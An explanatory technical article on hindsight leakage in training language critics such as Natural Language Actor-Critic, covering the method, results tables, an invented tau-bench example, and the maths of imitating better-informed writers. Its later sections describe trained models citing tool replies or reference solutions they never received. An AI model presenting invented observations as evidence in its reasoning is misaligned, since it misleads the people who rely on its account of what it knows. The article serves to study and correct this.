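# Hindsight leakage in the reasoning used to train critic models, and how it is corrected

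## Critics that judge an agent's actions in words

A critic model judges an AI agent's action before its outcome is known, and developers use these judgements to train the agent. Some recent critics give their judgements in sentences instead of numbers. They learn to do this by imitating example judgements, and the model that writes the examples often has access to what happened after the action. Hindsight leakage occurs when these examples include facts about the outcome that the critic will not have when it is in use.

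The main example is Natural Language Actor-Critic (NLAC), an algorithm for training agents that Hong, Liu and colleagues presented in *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, first posted on 4 December 2025. Understanding it requires some terms from reinforcement learning, most of which can be illustrated with a single customer's request.

### One request, in the terms of reinforcement learning

Tau-bench is a benchmark in which an agent plays the customer-service representative of a simulated business. In one retail scenario, a customer named Sofia Thomas asks to make "a couple of exchanges". The agent looks up her account with a database tool, finds a robotic vacuum cleaner suitable for pet hair, and asks her to confirm it. She agrees and gives a payment method. The agent then prepares to call the tool that changes her order.

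Each message or tool call is an action. Each reply from Sofia or line from the database is an observation. The state consists of the task description, including the shop's rules, and all the actions and observations so far. The policy is the model that reads the state and chooses the next action. When the conversation ends, the agent receives a score of 1 if the database holds the right entries and the agent broke none of the shop's rules, and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that adjust a policy so that it earns higher scores.

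Sofia has mentioned more than one exchange, but her agent is about to submit only the vacuum cleaner. The shop's rules allow only one call to the modification tool, so the tool will accept this exchange and reject any further one. The next observation will therefore look fine even though the agent has made a mistake. A good critic would object before the call, using only the state and the proposed action. The outcome is everything that becomes known only after the action, including the tool's reply, the later rejection and the final score.

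Many agents now run on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought, their thinking, before they answer. That thinking is ordinary text, so developers can train on it as they train on any other text. The usual method is imitation. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the trainer adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make a chosen target text $y$ more probable after a given input $x$. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy,

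$$-\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the target tokens before the $i$-th. Every token of the target counts towards this sum, and if the target includes thinking, the thinking counts too.

### What a critic adds to a final score

Suppose the agent serves Sofia badly and scores 0. Some of its actions were sensible (looking up the account, checking which vacuum cleaners were available) and one was a mistake, but the score doesn't identify which one. This is called the credit assignment problem, and it gets worse as episodes get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the subject, gives a typical range of 10 to more than 100 turns for agent tasks and cites one software-engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If the whole episode shares one score, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty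 as dozens of correct actions after it.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method, runs several attempts at the same task, compares each attempt's score with the group's average, and gives every token in an attempt the same credit. It needs no critic, which makes it simple and easy to scale. *CAPO* (2026), a paper on critics for agents, describes using a learned critic as a trade-off, because the critic can assign credit to particular steps but has to be trained.

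The traditional critic is a scalar critic, which estimates $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the total reward to expect if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$. If the only reward is a 1 for success at the end, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, this value is the probability of eventually succeeding, as *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) explains for a critic of states. A scalar critic might give Sofia's agent 0.2 for the tool call and 0.7 for asking a question first.

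Such a critic doesn't have to wait for the end of the conversation to learn. It can take one real step and then rely on its own estimate for the rest:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}).$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. This is a Bellman backup. Over many updates, the effect of a failure at the last step spreads backwards, one step at a time, to the action that caused it.

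If a critic gives a tool call only a score, such as 0.2, the policy learns that something is wrong but has to find a better action by sampling others. There are many to try, because an action can be any sentence or database call. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) argues that scalar critics may also be limited in what they can represent. The standard design maps the text to a number in a single pass through a network of fixed depth. For some families of tasks, computing the true value is P-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps. A single pass may be too shallow for that, however well the critic is trained.

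A language critic can write that the call will go through but will block the second exchange, and that the agent should first ask what else Sofia wants to change. This feedback points the policy toward a better action. *The Lighthouse of Language* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that numerical signals rank candidate actions well but give little guidance, while verbal feedback is richer but can be hard for agents to parse and act on. Prose is also harder to check than a number. A developer can compare a score of 0.2 directly with how often the agent succeeds, but has to interpret a paragraph before making the same comparison.

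### From many rollouts to one real step

The idea of expressing value in words predates NLAC. *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* (February 2024) defined a language value function and a language version of the Bellman equation. Feng, Liu and colleagues developed the framework, known as NLRL, in a November 2024 paper with the same title. NLAC aims to replace NLRL.

In NLRL, the critic's text summarizes what tends to happen from a given state. To produce a training target, the system plays the task forward several times, gives the rollouts (records of complete or partial attempts) to a language model, and asks it for a summary that evaluates the state. The critic then learns to write that summary from the state alone. Feng and colleagues point out that this language critic learns to imitate a text by cross-entropy, whereas an ordinary scalar critic fits the average of the returns by mean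 squared error. To improve the policy, a model reads the evaluations of several candidate actions, reasons about them and picks the best action, which the policy then learns to imitate.

This worked on the small problems Feng and colleagues tried, which were mazes, tic-tac-toe, a grid game called FrozenLake and a 5×5 version of the board game Breakthrough. In Breakthrough, a small trained critic judged which side was ahead with more than 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 61 per cent for the best untrained model they prompted and 50 per cent for guessing. A handful of moves and a few rollouts cover much of what can happen in these games, but not in a conversation with a customer. Hong and colleagues argue that listing the possible replies and actions in such a conversation, then fitting them all into a model's context, is infeasible.

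NLAC therefore uses single steps to train the critic to predict the future. Its first component is a language successor model, $M^\pi(\cdot \mid s_t,a_t)$. Given a state and an action, the model generates a short description of what will happen if the policy continues from there, including whether the task succeeds. It samples these descriptions, so it can predict different futures for the same state and action.

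The language Bellman backup supplies the text for the successor model to learn from. The system takes one stored step from an earlier conversation: the state, the action, the reward if any, and the next observation. A model reads the observation and predicts a continuation, $d_{t+1}$. A further prompt asks for a single account that joins the two, with more emphasis on the part that really happened:

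$$d_t = B(r_t, s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}, d_{t+1}), \qquad d_{t+1} \sim M^\pi(\cdot \mid s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}).$$

For Sofia's order, the real observation might be that the tool updated the order, and the predicted continuation might be that she then asks about a second item and the tool refuses. The combined description includes both and becomes the critic's target at the moment before the tool call. This works like the scalar backup, but with sentences in place of numbers. Because one real step is enough, that step can come from an older version of the policy. NLAC can therefore reuse old data (it is "off-policy"), whereas PPO and GRPO continually need fresh rollouts from the current policy.

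The evaluator then reads $k$ sampled futures and writes a critique, which gives a verdict on the action and justifies it by what may follow. In their experiments, Hong and colleagues set $k$ to 1 and merged the successor model and the evaluator into one output with two fields. "Future" holds a few sentences of prediction. "Optimality" holds a yes or a no and, after a no, one sentence on how to improve the action. The backup prompts specify a target with the same two fields, so the critic learns to imitate a complete evaluation. When the model is a reasoning model, the target also contains thinking, which must be corrected before the critic can train on it.

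The evaluator is meant to compare possible futures, so setting $k$ to 1 leaves it with only one future and no comparison to make. Hong and colleagues found one future sufficient for their tasks but allow that less predictable environments may need more.

The last component, the refinement policy, reads the state, the original action and the critique, and proposes a better action. After reading that a later modification would fail, Sofia's agent asks her to confirm that she has no other changes before it changes the order. In a game of 20 Questions, the agent had established that the hidden object was a fruit found in salads and had started asking about colours. According to the critique, taste or size might separate the candidates better, and the refined question was whether the fruit is common in fruit salad. The method allows several rounds of refinement, but the experiments used one.

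Two losses tie these parts together:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{B}_L M_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid s_t,a_t)\,\|\,M_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t,a_t)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_2 = -\log \pi_\theta(a_t^r \mid s_t).$$

The first trains the critic. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The distribution on the left, $\mathcal{B}_L M_{\bar\theta}$, covers the texts that the backup might write, and $\bar\theta$ is a slowly moving average of the model's parameters, which keeps the targets from shifting with every update. Writing $P$ for that distribution,

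$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M_\theta) = \sum_d P(d)\log P(d) - \sum_d P(d)\log M_\theta(d).$$

The first sum does not depend on $\theta$, so training can only affect the second, which is a cross-entropy. The critic is therefore trained to imitate the backup. The backup generates an evaluation with access to the next observation, and the critic learns to generate the same evaluation without it.

The second loss trains the policy to produce the refined action $a_t^r$ from the state alone, without a critique. This loss also trains the policy to imitate text whose writer had more information than the policy is given.

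The policy, the critic, the backup and the refinement policy are the same language model under different prompts. This avoids training several models but causes a problem late in a run. The losses train the model as a policy and as a critic, while the backup and the refinement policy depend on its general ability to follow instructions, which degrades as training goes on. Hong and colleagues eventually saw the score collapse to 0 in all their runs and chose to stop training before that point. Adding penalties for drifting from the original model prevented the collapse but did little for final performance.

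They also prove that the procedure converges to the best possible policy, but the proof relies heavily on its assumptions. One is that joining two verbal descriptions corresponds to a discounted sum in the network's internal representations. Another is that the refinement policy never returns an action that the critic rates lower than the original. No prompt can guarantee either assumption, so the theorem shows why the design is reasonable but not whether a given run will work.

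In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) have a stronger model write critiques of a weaker agent's mistakes, then train the agent on the text of both the critique and the corrected action. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) keeps a separate critic but rewards it for how much its feedback improves the actor's result. NLAC's critic gets no such reward. Its loss measures only how well it matches the target text, so the quality of that text matters a great deal.

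### What NLAC achieved

Hong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model without special reasoning training, and QwQ-32B, a mid-sized reasoning model. For math, they trained on 12,000 problems and tested on MATH500-Hard, a separate set of 500 competition problems at the highest difficulty level. For 20 Questions, they trained on 1,000 hidden objects and tested on 500 others, with GPT-5 answering the questions. For tau-bench, they trained on 2,500 retail scenarios, with GPT-5 playing the customers, and tested on 500 new retail scenarios and 500 airline scenarios. The training included no airline scenarios.

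Among the rival methods, rejection fine-tuning imitates only the successful attempts. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning method, uses a scalar critic to value each token. NLRL was limited to four rollouts and four candidate actions at a time to keep it manageable. Two other methods are reduced versions of NLAC. "Self-distillation" drops the learned critic and shows the refinement policy raw rollouts instead. "NLQL" keeps a critic that judges in words but replaces refinement with sampling four actions and imitating the one with the most favourable critique. Each fine-tuning method trained for the same number of gradient steps, and the scores are averages over three runs.

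| Model and method | MATH500-Hard (% correct) | 20 Questions (% won) | Tau-bench retail | Tau-bench airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompting only | 80.8 | 30.2 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rejection fine-tuning | 49.8 | 12.6 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 52.3 | 17.2 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 52.5 | 18.4 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NLRL | 53.4 | 25.8 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, self-distillation | 57.1 | 12.4 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
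| Qwen2.5-7B, NLQL | 56.4 | 24.2 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NLAC | 56.2 | 26.0 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| QwQ-32B, rejection fine-tuning | 69.4 | 22.0 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| QwQ-32B, PPO | 73.4 | 24.0 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| QwQ-32B, GRPO | 71.8 | 25.6 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| QwQ-32B, NLRL | 71.5 | 31.8 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| QwQ-32B, self-distillation | 70.1 | 26.8 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| QwQ-32B, NLQL | 71.2 | 31.4 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
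| QwQ-32B, NLAC | 72.7 | 32.1 | 0.56 | 0.43 |

As expected, NLAC does best on tasks with many steps. Its clearest gain is with the small model on retail, where it scores 0.42 against 0.32 for GRPO. Hong and colleagues report a 30 per cent improvement over standard reinforcement learning on 20 Questions and retail, which is consistent with the small model's result. For QwQ-32B, the gain over PPO on retail is only about 8 per cent (0.56 against 0.52), and the airline scores are 0.43 against 0.41.

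On mathematics, PPO beats NLAC with QwQ-32B, and both reduced versions score slightly higher than NLAC with the small model. This is unsurprising, since solving a problem is a single action with no later steps to anticipate, and the critic only learns to predict whether the answer is right. The small model trained with NLAC loses to GPT-5 without fine-tuning on all four tests, but the larger one beats GPT-5 on all except mathematics.

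The comparison with NLRL is mixed as well. On 20 Questions the two methods are 0.2 or 0.3 points apart, well within the sampling error of about two points for a single run on 500 objects. NLRL trained on four times as many samples, though, so a tie still favours NLAC on sample efficiency. On tau-bench NLRL falls well behind, and Hong and colleagues noticed that its critic rated nearly every action as good. They suspect that four rollouts were too few to show what could happen, and that the models' trained agreeableness also contributed.

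Where NLAC's agents do better than PPO's, it is probably partly because the policy can use the critic's written judgment to refine its actions. The ablations are consistent with this. Without refinement, retail performance drops from 0.42 to 0.29 for the small model and from 0.56 to 0.51 for the larger one, even though a critic that judges in words still chooses among the actions. Replacing the learned critic with raw rollouts lowers performance further, to 0.24 and 0.35.

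## How the outcome enters the critic's thinking

NLAC's critic learns from evaluations written by a model that has already read what happened next. Each evaluation follows a fixed format that makes knowledge of the outcome look like a forecast. The model's thinking before the evaluation has no such format, and the model tends to mention the outcome there.

### Two prompts for one evaluation

When the critic is in use, Hong and colleagues give it the conversation so far and the agent's latest action, then ask it to fill in the "Future" and "Optimality" fields.

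The model that writes the training target receives two prompts about the same conversation and action. The first includes the actual reply to the action, either a tool's output or a message from the customer, and the model writes a short description of what could happen next. The second includes the reply and this description together under "Future", and the model writes the critic's two fields.

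| | Critic in use | Model writing the target |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation so far, including the shop's rules | Yes | Yes |
| The agent's latest action | Yes | Yes |
| The reply to that action | No | Yes |
| A continuation predicted from that reply | No | Yes |
| The final score | No | Sometimes |
| Instruction for "Future" | Predict one possible scenario | Combine the observed reply with the predicted continuation |

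Neither of the two prompts for writing targets has a slot for the final score, but the backup formula includes the reward, and a later prompt for correcting the thinking refers to "the final score if provided". Tau-bench gives a reward only at the end of a conversation, so the score is probably available only for the last action.

In Sofia's case, the only real event the model sees after the tool call is the update to her order. The refusal may have followed later in that conversation, but the model has only predicted it. If the model's thinking treats the refusal as a fact, it relies on a guess that may be wrong. Even if the guess is right, the critic won't have it.

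A reader can't tell from the finished fields whether the writer had seen the tool's reply or only expected it. In the critique that Hong and colleagues print for Sofia's order, the tool "will successfully update the first order" and a later attempt will fail, and the future tense fits either case. Training a critic on such text is reasonable, because the critic learns which replies tend to follow which actions, much as a weather forecaster learns by comparing each morning's conditions with the weather that followed. The outcome serves as the correct answer, which the critic must learn to reach from the state alone.

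### Why the thinking gives the outcome away

A critic's thinking should show how to get from the state to the answer. The model that writes the target does not have to work this out. It is instructed to combine the reply with the continuation, so it plans its answer by going over the reply. Hong and colleagues call the resulting thinking "an unsuitable training target" because it refers to information that the critic does not receive. They describe this as normal for reasoning models and give no figure for how often it happens. If the action was good, the prompt allows only the word "Yes" under "Optimality", so any argument for the verdict has to be in the thinking.

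An experiment in maths suggests that how early a model states the answer depends on its instructions as well as on whether it can see the answer. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a model solve the same 935 problems with the answer hidden or shown. With the answer hidden, 26.6 per cent of solutions stated it within the first fifth of the thinking. This rose to 36.0 per cent when the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive the solution first, and to 47.4 per cent when the prompt showed the answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. NLAC's prompt doesn't dictate a verdict, so the comparison is inexact, but it does require the model to use the outcome.

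The problem mainly affects models that always think first. Of the two models that Hong and colleagues trained, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct can write the two fields straight away, in which case its target contains no thinking. Its one-sentence explanation could still mention the outcome, but has little room for it. QwQ-32B can't skip the thinking so easily. In its model card, *QwQ-32B*, the developers advise users to start every output with the marker that opens the thinking, because empty thinking can lower the quality. The standard template adds this marker automatically. The instruction to output "exactly" two fields therefore affects only what comes after the thinking.

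Developers can switch off thinking in newer models such as Qwen3, whose chat template then inserts an empty thinking section, as Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* explains. This would keep the outcome out of the target's thinking, but the critic would have no reasoning to imitate.

Some related methods avoid the problem by showing a model the outcome without letting it write anything new. In *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model scores the same recorded response twice, once in its ordinary context and once with an added line about what the environment returned. The agent wrote the response before that result existed, so the response can't cite it. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a student model predicts likely mistakes from the problem, the tools and the environment.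 A teacher then scores the student's words with access to the actual mistakes, under a heading that includes "privileged, do not reveal". In NLAC, by contrast, the model with the extra information writes the text itself.

### An invented example, with its leaks marked

The published critique for Sofia's order includes only the two fields, so the thinking below is invented. It assumes that the tool accepted the vacuum cleaner, that in the predicted continuation Sofia asks for another change and the tool refuses, and that the writer knows the final score, which is 0.

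The state includes two of the shop's rules that matter here. The retail policy in *τ-bench* (2024) requires the agent to list the details of a change and get an explicit yes before it updates the database. In the *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) version, the once-only rule applies to each order separately and also fixes the payment method.

> Sofia confirmed the vacuum cleaner and gave a payment method, so the agent had permission to make the call. The tool returned the updated order, so the details were correct **(open: the tool's reply)**. She then asked for another change and the tool refused **(open: the predicted continuation)**. The final score was 0, so this call must have been the mistake **(open: the score)**. Her other item is certainly in the same order **(hidden: unexplained certainty)**. The only detail worth checking is her request for "a couple of exchanges" **(hidden: attention to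 the detail that mattered)**. The rules allow only one item change per order, so a second would fail.

The first and last sentences contain no leak. Open leakage is visible in the wording, for example when the passage mentions the tool's reply or the score. In hidden leakage, the outcome influences the conclusion, the confidence or the choice of evidence without being mentioned.

The claim that the tool returned the updated order openly leaks the next observation, because the critic has to judge the call before the tool replies. In maths, the equivalent is mentioning the reference solution, the answer key or a hint. According to *Is More Privileged Information Better?* (2026), trained models may refer to these even when their input contains only the question.

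A sentence about the order's new status is harder to classify. The tool's reply would show that status, but a critic could also predict it correctly from the shop's rules, which specify the status an order gets after a change of items. The sentence leaks the outcome only by claiming that the change has already happened.

"The final score was 0" is an obvious leak. It is also weak evidence against any particular step, because a final score doesn't show which step caused the failure (the credit assignment problem). Whether "This attempt will fail" is a leak is less clear, because the critic's prompt requires a prediction of success or failure. Even complete confidence in failure can be legitimate. For example, if the agent had earlier changed another order without getting confirmation, it would already have broken a rule, and a critic could conclude without seeing any score that the attempt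 had failed.

**Unexplained certainty.** Sofia asked for a couple of exchanges but never said that both items were in the same order. If they are in different orders, the tool will accept both changes. From the state, the critic could warn that the second change might fail, but it could not conclude that her other item is "certainly" in this order. Confident wording alone isn't enough to identify this kind of leak, because the last sentence of the passage is just as confident and the rules justify it.

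Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured a similar loss of doubt in maths. They gave a reasoning model 100 problems and counted words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" in its responses. The model averaged 182.5 of these words per response when it worked alone, 8.8 when it saw a full solution with the thinking included, and 159.8 when it saw the solution without the thinking. Responses written with the thinking included were also much shorter than those written alone, but even per thousand tokens, the count fell from about 14 to about 5. A tool's short reply probably reveals less than a full worked solution, so the effect on a critic's thinking could be much smaller than the drop from 182.5 to 8.8 suggests.

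Certainty can also leak through a progress estimate that doesn't mention the result. In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026), a second model reads a successful attempt and its result, then replaces the agent's estimates of its own progress at each step. The agent learns to produce the new estimates from the history alone. These estimates may be more optimistic early on because the second model's input included the successful result.

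Knowing the outcome can lead a writer to focus on the detail that mattered and skip the others. Before the tool replies, a careful critic has several things to check, including whether Sofia agreed to this vacuum cleaner, whether the payment method is valid, and whether the call uses the right item numbers. Thinking that goes straight to "a couple of exchanges" may do so because its writer already knows where the trouble will come from. Every statement in it can be true and present in the state, so that the missing checks are the only sign that the writer knew the outcome.

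But an early focus on the right detail doesn't prove that the writer knew the outcome. A good critic might also go straight to that detail, because the once-only rule is explicit and the policy requires the agent to collect all the items before it makes the call. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that more than a quarter of the solutions written without the answer stated it early.

Some developers deliberately use hindsight to choose the relevant detail. In *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026), a model reads a whole attempt and its result, then writes a short diagnosis for each turn, for example that the agent invented an identity. A teacher model receives the diagnosis but not the later events. Even if the diagnosis doesn't mention those events, the first model needed them to find the fault.

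Evidence from story writing suggests that models find it hard to avoid hidden leakage. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and had them write a story. The word never appeared in the stories, but models could still pick which of two stories went with a given word up to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. One story written with the secret word "violin" described a slender stringed instrument. Short jokes showed no leakage, partly because several models told the same stock joke whatever the word was. A critic's thinking is more like a story than a joke because it leaves many choices about what to mention, though the models in this experiment were not judging actions.

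A passage may therefore look the same with or without a hidden leak, because the leak lies in how the model came to write it. The tool's reply influenced the choice of evidence if the model's thinking would not have concentrated on the second item had the tool rejected the first change.

### What the critic could have known

Verb tense is a poor guide to leakage. "Sofia confirmed the vacuum cleaner" is fine despite the past tense, because her message came before the tool call. "The tool returned the product details" is also fine if it refers to the earlier search, but a filter that removed every sentence containing "the tool returned" would delete it along with any real leaks. Future-tense sentences can also leak. "She will ask to change a lamp next" would be a leak if Sofia had never mentioned a lamp.

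A better method is to check each claim against what was known at the time. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) applies this idea to questions about history. For each fact $f_i$ in a response and a cutoff date $t_c$, a function $\phi(f_i; t_c)$ is 1 if the fact is admissible and 0 otherwise. For NLAC's critic, the cutoff comes just after the agent chooses its action and before any reply. Sofia's request, the earlier search results and the shop's rules would get a 1, and the reply to the call would get a 0.

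Predictions need a further check, because they concern events after the cutoff and the critic's job is to make them. One can check whether the state gives a reason for the prediction and whether that reason justifies the confidence. "The tool will probably update the order, since the item is available and she has agreed" and "a second change to this order would fail" both pass. "She will ask for a second change to this order" needs a "probably" or a "may", because she mentioned only a couple of exchanges.

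A correct conclusion still needs reasoning that supports it. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) tested models on maths problems they had failed in all 12 earlier attempts. Seeing the solution made them much more accurate, but among the confirmed improvements, 33.3 per cent of the responses closely reproduced the solution and only 45.7 per cent were self-contained. The critic's training targets could have the same weakness. If the reasoning works only because its writer had read the tool's reply, deleting the mention of that reply leaves the conclusion unsupported.

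### A second leak, in the refined action

The refinement policy, whose output the policy imitates, also has the original action and its critique as extra information. It writes a line of thought before the revised action. For Sofia's order, that line is about checking for other changes, which makes sense as a first attempt because she had asked for a couple of exchanges.

The prompt includes an instruction not to mention the previous action or its evaluation. Hong and colleagues nevertheless expect a reasoning model to mention the critique in the thinking that precedes its output. To give an invented example, it might write: "The evaluation found that changing the order now would block her second exchange, so I should replace the tool call with a question." In a real conversation, the policy will have neither the evaluation nor the tool call at that point, because it has not yet chosen an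 action and no critic has judged one.

The critique that leaks into the critic's thinking contains a forecast rather than the observed outcome, so strictly this is a leak of privileged information, which can be anything available only during training, rather than of hindsight. For example, in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) train agents on tau-bench's retail tasks using a stronger agent's tool calls, or hints based on them.

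The leak into the policy can also affect the customer more directly, because the policy talks to Sofia. If it learns to justify its actions by citing evaluations, it may do so in conversations where nobody has evaluated anything. Hong and colleagues therefore correct the thinking in both the critic's and the policy's targets, using a separate prompt for each.

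## Why reasoning that cites the outcome is a bad training target

A critic trained on the uncorrected thinking that Hong and colleagues describe would keep citing outcomes after training, when it has no outcome to refer to. This follows from how cross-entropy treats a target that varies while the input stays the same.

### What imitation learns when the outcome varies

Suppose an agent is about to change a customer's order without checking whether it has shipped. In this invented example, 70 per cent of conversations with identical text up to this point involve an order that is still in the warehouse, and the tool makes the change. In the other 30 per cent, the order has shipped and the tool returns an error. The critic can't tell the two cases apart because it reads the same text in both.

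The model that writes the training targets receives the tool's reply before writing them. Suppose for simplicity that it writes only two texts. After a success, its reasoning includes "the tool succeeded" and it approves the action. After an error, its reasoning includes "the tool failed" and it advises looking up the order first.

Let $o$ be the reply, $p(o \mid s,a)$ its probability, and $T(y \mid s,a,o)$ the probability that the writer produces text $y$ after reading it. The critic $M$ has to assign its probabilities from the state $s$ and the action $a$ alone. Its average cross-entropy loss is

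$$L(M) = -\sum_o p(o \mid s,a) \sum_y T(y \mid s,a,o)\,\log M(y \mid s,a) = -\sum_y \bar T(y \mid s,a)\,\log M(y \mid s,a),$$

where

$$\bar T(y \mid s,a) = \sum_o p(o \mid s,a)\, T(y \mid s,a,o).$$

The two forms are equal because $M$ doesn't depend on $o$. $\bar T$ is the average of the writer's distributions, each weighted by how often its reply occurs. As with NLAC's first loss, this cross-entropy differs from the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar T \,\|\, M)$ only by an amount that training can't change, and the divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when $M = \bar T$. The best possible imitator therefore reproduces the average. For the tool call,

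$$M^*(\text{“the tool succeeded”}) = 0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7.$$

The trained critic writes "the tool succeeded" in 70 per cent of its samples and "the tool failed" in 30 per cent, each time citing an observation it never had. Longer training won't fix this because the loss reinforces this behavior.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, 2020) proved this result for agents that imitate a better-informed teacher, and called it policy averaging. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, 2026) give a version for language models. At each token, the average covers everything the hidden information could still be, given the problem and the text so far.

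That last condition explains why a leaked evaluation reads so smoothly. Before the critic's thinking mentions the reply, both outcomes are open. After the words "the tool", the critic samples "succeeded" with probability 0.7. Once it has, only the targets written after successful calls match the text so far, so the rest of the evaluation follows them and ends in approval. Each sample is consistent, and readers can't tell from its wording that the premise was a guess.

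No sample from the critic contains "the tool will probably succeed". The critic learns the average of what the writer produces across all the cases, so it gives probability only to texts that the writer produces in at least one of them, and a writer who has always read the reply has no reason to give odds. The critic's uncertainty shows up only as disagreement between samples, which a reader of a single sample can't see. If a scalar critic is fitted by squared error to the same data, in which the tool succeeds 70% of the time, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, it predicts the average, 0.7, which is the correct value.

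Hossain and colleagues also calculate the loss that remains at the optimum. Measured as the average divergence from the writer's distributions, it equals the mutual information between the text and the hidden information, or how much one could learn about the reply by reading the text. In the example this is $-0.7\ln 0.7 - 0.3\ln 0.3 \approx 0.61$ nats. Any model that predicts chance events has some remaining loss, so this isn't a fault in itself.

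The derivation assumes plenty of data for each state, but a long conversation with a customer rarely happens twice. The training set usually holds one reply per state, which a large enough model could memorise. The critic should approach the 70/30 split on new conversations if it generalises well from similar ones.

### Invented evidence

The clearest examples of a trained model citing information it never had come from models trained for mathematical and visual reasoning, which answer questions instead of judging actions. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) studies on-policy self-distillation, in which one model acts as both student and teacher. The student answers a question. The teacher, the same model with a reference solution added to its prompt, then assigns probabilities to each token of the student's answer, and the student learns to match them.

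After this training, the student had to say whether the mean of a sample lay within a dollar of the population mean. Its input contained no reference solution, but it wrote that "the reference solution uses 9 values" and assumed that the sample had nine prices. Later it began to recheck its calculation because the reference solution supposedly gave the answer "No". Yang and colleagues found that such references kept increasing over 100 training steps, while validation accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell.

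In a comparison run with a separate, larger teacher that was given only the question, the divergence between student and teacher fell steadily. With the informed teacher, it dipped for a few steps and then flattened out close to its starting value, as expected from the mutual-information floor.

They attribute the decline to the way individual updates differ from the average update, which they consider harmless. Each update uses particular questions and solutions, so it pushes the student towards those solutions as well as towards the average. Early on, the shared part of the push is large and the student improves. Once the student is close to the average, mostly the example-specific part remains, and the student starts to memorize links between questions and their solutions. This fits the timing of the peak, though the rise in references and the fall in accuracy could have another common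 cause.

A critic trained on leaked thinking might fare worse. The informed model writes NLAC's targets, so they contain phrases such as "the tool returned" verbatim. Invented tool replies are also harder to spot than invented reference solutions, because the conversation contains many real tool replies.

Training with privileged information can still help on balance. Hossain and colleagues used the same method on three sizes of Qwen3 and measured average gains on competition mathematics of 3.05 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 1.98 for the 4-billion and 0.14 for the 8-billion. In their review of the field, *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) warn that information that gives away too much leads the student to memorise shortcuts it won't have at test time. They also warn about benchmarks such as AIME, which has only thirty questions, so a single question can move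 a score by more than three points. Hossain and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging 12 attempts per question over three competitions, but a gain of 0.14 points is still too small to distinguish from zero.

### Thinking that does no inferential work

In the tool-call example, the critic makes its whole forecast when it picks "succeeded" or "failed". Anything in the conversation that affects the odds, such as how long ago the customer placed the order, has to influence the probability of that pick, which the network computes in a single pass. The sentences that follow only spell out what the pick implies. Written reasoning lets a model work through a problem in steps, which might relieve the single-pass limit that *Bringing Value Models Back* describes for scalar critics. The critic loses most of that benefit if its reasoning starts from an invented result.

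The model then uses the result it invented as evidence for everything that follows. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this a self-delusion and illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trains on records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records leave out what the expert knew.

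The model predicts correctly when it watches the expert choose. It gives each box a probability of ½, and once the expert has opened box 1, it predicts a prize there, since the expert never opens the wrong box. When the model makes the choice, it picks a box at random but treats the pick as if the expert had made it, so it is certain that the box holds the prize. The correct probability is still ½. Ortega and colleagues fix this by treating the model's own output as an intervention, which may change what happens next but carries no information about where the prize already was.

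*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes the same error in share trading. A model learns only from the trades of an expert who has private information. In those records, a purchase is good evidence that the price is about to rise, so the model still predicts a profit when it makes the purchase itself, even though its own purchase is no evidence of a rise.

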